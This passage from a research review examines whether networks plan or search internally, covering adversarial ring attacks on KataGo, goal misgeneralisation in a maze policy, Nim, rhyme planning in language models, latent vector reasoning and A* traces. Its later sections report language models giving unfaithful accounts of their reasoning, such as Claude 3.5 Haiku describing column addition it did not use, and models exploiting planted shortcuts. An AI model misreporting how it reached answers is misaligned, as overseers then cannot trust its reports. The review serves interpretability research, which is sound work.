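The defences made KataGo harder to attack, and search can be effective against some versions of the attack (fifth row). But the successful attacks differ from the old ones mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it, and people find these versions about equally easy to defend against. The results fit better with a network that has learned exceptions for the rings it has seen than with one that has learned a correct rule for rings. Such details should hardly matter to a network with a correct rule.

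These win rates are for networks up to May 2024, not later ones. Tseng and colleagues also cite a study from the same year that found a program combining convolution with a transformer was more robust to ring positions, but still vulnerable.

KataGo's other failures don't all suggest the same learned shortcut. One adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones. KataGo played as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented it. Another adversary, from 2022, got KataGo to pass too early when KataGo played without search. Banning such passes stopped that attack completely, but nobody in these studies found an equally simple fix for rings.

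### The right route to a different goal

A network can also navigate well but head for the wrong goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained to reach cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the network remains skilled in unfamiliar situations but pursues an unintended goal.

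Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances:

- from the cheese to the corner, in a straight line;
- from the fork to the cheese, in steps;
- from the fork to the cheese, in a straight line.

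The network was less likely to choose the cheese as each distance increased. The effect of the third distance is odd, since an ideal agent would consider only the number of steps. The network seems to choose nearby cheese partly because it looks close. However, the team was cautious about this influence, which was weak or absent in some of the networks trained with other cheese areas.

Mini and colleagues tested whether they could change the network's goal separately from its ability to find a route. Halfway through the network, they found 11 of 128 channels that were active at the location of the cheese. Without retraining the network, they then set one of 32,768 activations, in one of these channels, to a high value at another place in the maze. The network often went there instead of to the real cheese.

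A rule such as "go up and to the right" can't easily explain this result on its own. The network can find routes to other places when its internal marker for the goal moves, so it probably makes many of its trips to the corner because the corner outweighs the cheese as a goal. The experiment doesn't completely separate these two explanations. Editing worked less well for places far from the usual path to the corner. Even editing all 11 channels was less effective than moving the real cheese, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's location.

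The study also doesn't establish how the network finds its routes. Its mazes contain no loops, so a local rule like dead-end filling could solve them. The steering experiment shows that route-finding still works when the goal changes, but it doesn't rule out that the network uses heuristic shortcuts to find the route.

### Nim and the limits of local patterns

The game of Nim, like path-finding in small graphs, has an exact solution, so researchers can check every answer. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

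The solution to Nim, which Charles Bouton proved in 1901, depends on parity (whether a number is odd or even). In the modern notation used in *Massively Parallel Proof-Number Search for Impartial Games and Beyond* (2025), a position is lost for the player to move exactly when the exclusive or of the heap sizes is zero. This means that when the sizes are written in binary, one above another, every column contains an even number of ones.

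Take heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Three columns are odd, so the player to move can win. The winning move must change the digits in those three columns within one heap. Only the heap of 9 has a one in the eights column, so it is the only heap that this change makes smaller. The change turns 1001 into 0010, so the only winning move is to take 7 counters from the heap of 9, leaving 2.

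Now suppose the second heap has a different size and everything else stays the same:

| Counters in the second heap | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters to leave in the heap of 9 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In Nim, a player who can see only the other four heaps can't tell which of these four moves wins. One missing detail can make the rest of the position useless, so a rule based on local patterns is unreliable. In chess or Go, by contrast, seeing most of the board usually gives some indication of who is ahead.

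Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim in *Impartial Games*, a study they have since revised. In the position above, the program's policy gave a probability of 97.4% to a losing move, leaving 1 counter in the heap of 9. The reported percentages imply that the search tried the winning move once in 65,536 simulations and about nine times in four million. In this game's starting position, which the program saw constantly in training, the policy gave the winning move 97.9%.

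The error doesn't show which rule the network used. The network may have ignored the second heap, since leaving 1 counter would be correct if that heap were empty. It may also have confused the position with a familiar one, or learned some other pattern. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by changing one heap at a time and checking whether the network's preferred move changes as expected under each explanation.

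### Why is Nim hard to learn?

The program became less accurate as Zhou and Riis added heaps. With seven heaps, its policy chose a winning move hardly more often than a random policy. Its value function evaluated 90% of positions correctly with five heaps, over 60% with six, and about 50% with seven.

A network that always predicted "won" would also score 90% on the five-heap game if every position counted equally. The heaps start at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which gives 3,840 possible positions. The first four heaps can have 2 × 4 × 6 × 8 = 384 combinations of sizes, and for each of them exactly one size of the fifth heap makes the position lost, so 384 positions, or 10%, are lost. With seven heaps, the same prediction would be right about 94% of the time. The policy results are therefore better evidence of what the program had learned.

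Zhou and Riis tested whether self-play was the problem by replacing the networks with tables that stored a separate policy and value for every position. In the five-heap game, the policy table reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice the policy network's. Self-play therefore provided enough information to learn much of the game, but the network did not learn a general rule from it.

Zhou and Riis also tried a version of Nim in which each player owns certain heaps and can take counters only from those. The program learned it within ten rounds of training. They attribute this to the absence of parity, but the best strategy in this version is just to take one counter at a time. The result shows that the training setup can work, but a game whose best strategy is complicated and doesn't depend on parity would be a fairer comparison.

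Ordinary games can hide this kind of weakness. Suppose a game starts with one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1. Taking the whole heap of 2 leaves an even number of single counters, so the player who does this wins whatever happens next. A program can therefore win every game from this start by memorising one move, without learning to count. Zhou and Riis call such a program a champion, and distinguish it from an expert, which plays correctly in every position. KataGo's results against ordinary opponents were likewise a poor guide to how it would handle rings.

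A small parity problem can also mislead Leela's chess network. Zhou and Riis built a chess position that works like a simple Nim game, and an earlier version of the network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4% and the winning one 20.7%. But its value function rated the winning move correctly, and the search found it after examining a few positions. In Nim with many heaps, the value function doesn't help the search in this way.

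A later result suggests that networks struggle more to learn the rule than to represent it. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network for three-heap Nim whose weights were constructed from the known solution. A check of all 512 positions with up to seven counters in each heap found that the network never loses from a winning position. This game is much smaller than those Zhou and Riis used, and constructing the weights required knowing the solution in advance.

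## Do language models plan ahead internally?

A language model can write out a plan before it answers, or form one in its activations without showing it. Readers can check the steps of a written plan, but they can't tell from the text whether the model used them. To find an internal plan, researchers have to read and change the model's activations, as they did with the Sokoban and chess networks.

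A language model produces one token per forward pass, so an internal plan for a whole line of text has to carry over from one pass to the next. Attention makes this possible because the model can use activations from earlier tokens when it processes each new one.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such a plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written the line to end with it.

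To find out, they trained a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and imitates the model's feed-forward layers with 30 million features. They then traced which features had led to the word "rabbit". Several important features were active at the newline token that ends the first line. At that token, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", before the model wrote any of the second line.

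Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing the model's features. When they suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit", without "like a". When they suppressed the features for both words and injected one for "green", "green" became more likely as the last word, but only if they made the change at the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word in 70% of cases.

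This is look-ahead, because a word the model has not yet written affects the words before it. It is weaker evidence of search, because the model represents two possible endings but the experiments don't show that it works out the line each would need and compares them. The preparation can also be shallow, as in a poem about a bot named Claude, where the injected word produced "who tried to be helpful and green".

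The method explains one prompt at a time. It gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. The transcoder may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. The method also copies the model's attention patterns, so it can't show why the model attended to one token rather than another. Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as proof that such mechanisms exist and don't claim to measure how common they are.

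### Planning ahead or looking back

Nobody outside Anthropic can inspect Claude's weights, so other teams looked for the same mechanism in models with public weights. How to interpret their results depends on where they intervene. The last word of the first line contains the rhyme sound, so if changing the activations there changes the rhyme, the model may have planned, or it may look back at that word when it needs a rhyme. The newline has no sound of its own, so an effect there shows that the model has already copied or computed something for later use.

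Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's activations over lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token. Doing this at the last word switched the rhyme in every model, and in most of them the new rhyme appeared about as reliably as the original normally did. Doing it at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

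*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found a similar split by patching in activations from a line with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the newline at layer 33 produced the new rhyme 63% of the time, give or take about 15 points. The last word's influence dropped sharply around layer 30 as the newline's rose. Five attention heads carried most of the information from the last word to the newline.

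In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the newline had almost no effect, although probes could detect the coming rhyme there. These models store the information at the newline but use the last word instead. The result for Gemma comes from only five pairs of prompts. It concerns the rhyme sound, so it doesn't show that the model had chosen a particular word by the end of the first line.

A third attempt, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), first reported a replication in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one poem, injecting a feature for "around" raised that word's probability from about 0.00000005 to 0.46, but only at the last token before the rhyming word. An effect there doesn't show planning ahead, because the model has only the rhyming word left to write. A correction in July 2026 added that the same intervention at the newline has no effect in these models.

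### Larger models plan a little further

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for internal planning. A representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word later (forward planning) and to write a context that suits the word (backward planning). Backward planning is look-ahead as defined earlier.

They tested both on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because the next word is "accountant". Among Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the two smallest always wrote "a". Only the largest wrote "an" more than 80% of the time when it was needed. Setting the features for the planned word to zero made a correct "an" less likely. In sentences where a model had failed, multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion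 parameters.

The "accountant" feature pushes the output towards "an" mostly through other features, including ones that promote "a" or "an", rather than directly. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the intervention while holding all other features fixed, which leaves only the direct effect on the output, and found that the effect became much weaker.

In couplets, by contrast, the Qwen models began the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that detect the end of a line of poetry made the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme. To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen steered the model towards a new rhyme while it wrote the second line. They then removed the last word from this line and from the original one, and had the steered model complete both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in each, so the new line led up to the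 new rhyme no better than the original did.

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from a related test. They deleted the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then asked each model to supply the missing word. All 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. After steering, they produced the new rhyme about as often. The two results are compatible if the models begin to prepare a rhyme only a few words before they need it. Hanna and Ameisen found some signs of this in the larger Qwen models, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the phrase "in the night".

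Scale probably helps, but it isn't the only factor. Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice the size of Gemma-3-27B and doesn't use the newline. Maar and colleagues also found that instruction-tuned models scored higher than their untuned versions. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) reports that within a model family, probes predict features of a coming answer better in larger models, but that this trend doesn't hold across families. Successful probes don't necessarily show planning, though. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could also predict the output of a model that just counts 0, 2, 4, 6.

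Writing a rhyme also demands much less than searching for a puzzle's solution. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) used test results to separate two planning abilities. Operational reasoning rose strongly with model size (an estimated effect of 4.34) and with written reasoning. The ability to explore combinations of states in a problem hardly changed with size (0.07) and did not improve with written reasoning. These results suggest that models can improve at one kind of planning without improving at search.

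### Reasoning in vectors

A model can also reason over several passes without writing words. In Coconut, short for chain of continuous thought, the model skips the step that turns its final activations into a token and uses them directly as the next input. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes the general scheme, which one can write as

input at step k + 1 = final activations at step k

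When a model reasons in writing and two branches of a graph look equally promising, it must write down one and may have to come back for the other. A vector could contain both, for example as half of the vector for node B plus half of the vector for node C, and the next step could extend both branches. This would resemble breadth-first search, which explores all branches one step at a time.

The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes Coconut as able to encode several branches at once in this way. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) reports that, on arithmetic word problems, the vectors of a later model of the same kind contain evidence of three to four solution paths on average.

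But a model that is unsure between B and C also gives both some probability, without extending either. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) compared Coconut with control models that lacked parts of its design or training. Some controls showed the same apparent breadth-first search, so seeing it in Coconut doesn't establish that feeding vectors back into the model causes it. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) found signs of several simultaneous candidates only in models trained from scratch. Models adapted from ordinary language models settled on one candidate or used a shortcut that didn't need several.

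Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether Coconut's vectors affect the answer in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*. They trained four open models to reason either in words or in these vectors. On multiple-choice questions, they then replaced each model's reasoning with its reasoning from a different question.

| Model | Accuracy with words, before and after the swap | Answers changed | Accuracy with vectors, before and after the swap | Answers changed |
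|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 → 43.4 | 52.8 | 60.9 → 61.0 | 17.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 → 25.3 | 73.1 | 39.7 → 40.6 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 → 37.3 | 62.3 | 71.3 → 69.9 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.9 | 74.4 → 71.0 | 23.1 |

Swapping in the wrong words greatly reduced accuracy, while swapping in the wrong vectors hardly affected it. The models evidently didn't need what the vectors contained to answer these questions. But the questions came from MMLU, a general test on which a model can often recall the answer, and the models had learned to use the vectors on logic problems. Zhang and colleagues didn't swap vectors on a graph problem, where the same result would be stronger evidence against internal search. When they reran the original Coconut experiment, GPT-2 scored 96.3% on one such task, ProsQA, using vectors and 77.7% using written reasoning.

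They also planted shortcuts in the training data. In one experiment, option C was correct for about 75% of the training questions. On a balanced test, about 70% of the Coconut model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% after ordinary training. In another experiment, they gave each training question a passage related to its correct answer. The model was then right almost every time when the passage pointed to the correct answer, 13% of the time without a passage, and almost never when the passage pointed to a wrong answer.

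These models clearly exploit a shortcut when the data contains one, but it is less clear that reasoning in vectors is the cause. Errors due to the passage rose from 20% after the first round of training, which used only written reasoning, to nearly 100% after the second. By then, however, the model had also trained longer on the biased data. Zhang and colleagues call their own explanation largely speculative.

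*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (September 2026) found the opposite. It trained five GPT-like models on a longer version of ProsQA, and all did well on familiar problems. Models that answered directly, received meaningless pause tokens or wrote out proofs relied on shortcuts based on the graph's local structure and did poorly on unfamiliar problems. The two that reasoned in vectors instead learned to expand the set of reachable nodes at each step and could solve problems that needed more steps than those in training.

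Vectors can therefore support something close to search when a model trains on a task where search helps. Adding vectors to a pretrained language model doesn't ensure that it will search this way, perhaps because the model can already answer many questions without them.

### Models that write out A*

Searches that a model writes out are easier to check, especially if the model imitates a known algorithm. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 380 million weights from scratch to solve mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of A* solving it, and the resulting path. The trace listed every cell that A* put on its open list or expanded, with the cost so far and the estimated remaining cost.

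A program replayed each trace the model wrote. It rejected the trace if any operation was illegal, such as entering a wall or expanding a cell that wasn't on the open list, or if the final path didn't follow from the trace. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on swapped traces, pairing each maze and its correct path with the A* trace from a different maze. The table shows the percentage of mazes solved and how many of the correct answers came with a valid trace.

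| Training mazes | Traces in training | Solved, same kind of maze | Valid traces among correct answers | Solved, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0 | – | 0.1 |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9 | 97.7 | 0.0 |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2 | 81.1 | 62.1 |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1 | 0.0 | 95.4 |

In the fourth row, nearly a fifth of the correct answers followed an invalid trace. Among models trained on a smaller set of mazes without loops, the share of valid traces fell from 88% on problems of familiar length to 52% on the longest ones. These results alone don't show that the models didn't use their traces, because the check is strict. A trace of 2,000 tokens has about 400 operations. If a model got each one right 99.9% of the time, only 67% of its traces would be free of errors (0.999^400), and it might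 still be using nearly everything it wrote.

Training on the swapped traces, which are unrelated to the maze being solved, raised the success rate from 10% to 83%, slightly more than training on correct traces did. The improvement therefore doesn't require a meaningful trace. Writing any trace gives the model thousands of extra forward passes before it answers, and it might use some of them to work on the maze in its activations. Extra tokens don't always help this way, because the model with pause tokens in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* still learned shortcuts. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest instead that the trace may work like an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not people can interpret it.

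Models trained on correct traces may still use them, since two models can reach the same accuracy by different methods. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share of swapped traces grew. We would expect the initial fall if models make some use of traces that are usually reliable, but inconsistent training data could also cause it.

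Further training made the text less reliable. Valmeekam and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions, as developers do with many deployed reasoning models. For the model trained on random walls and correct traces, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of valid traces among its correct answers fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. This decline isn't inevitable, since the model trained on mazes without loops kept about 98% of its traces valid.

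Trace length was also an unreliable sign of careful search. For the model trained on mazes without loops, the rank correlation between trace length and the number of steps A* needed was 0.98 on familiar mazes but 0.02 on mazes with random walls. Given 100 grids with no maze to solve, the model found a path in only five, and it often kept writing until it ran out of space.

### What a written search leaves open

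Deployed models can also misdescribe their methods, although they write in ordinary language, which no program can replay like an A* trace. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features approximated the sum as about 92, and another computed its last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding the digits in columns and carrying the 1.

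That explanation came after the answer and couldn't have influenced it. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, as the effect of swapping words in Zhang's experiment shows. But such reasoning isn't necessarily an accurate record of how the model reached its answer, because the model may have settled on the answer before it began to write. Maar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models that had been nudged towards a wrong answer wrote reasoning to justify it. They regard this as a form of internal planning, in which the model plans to end with the answer and writes an argument that leads up to it.

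A written search could therefore be the computation that produced an answer, a justification for an answer the model had already chosen, or text that gives the model time to compute something else. To distinguish these, researchers could take a maze with two routes, replace the model's trace with one that finds the longer route, and see which route the model gives. If it gives the longer route, it is using the content of the trace, but if it still gives the shorter one, it must have found that route some other way.

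Valmeekam and colleagues recommend that people who depend on a model's answer verify it with something other than the model, instead of trusting the reasoning. This is simple for a maze, where a program can follow the path and check whether it reaches the goal.
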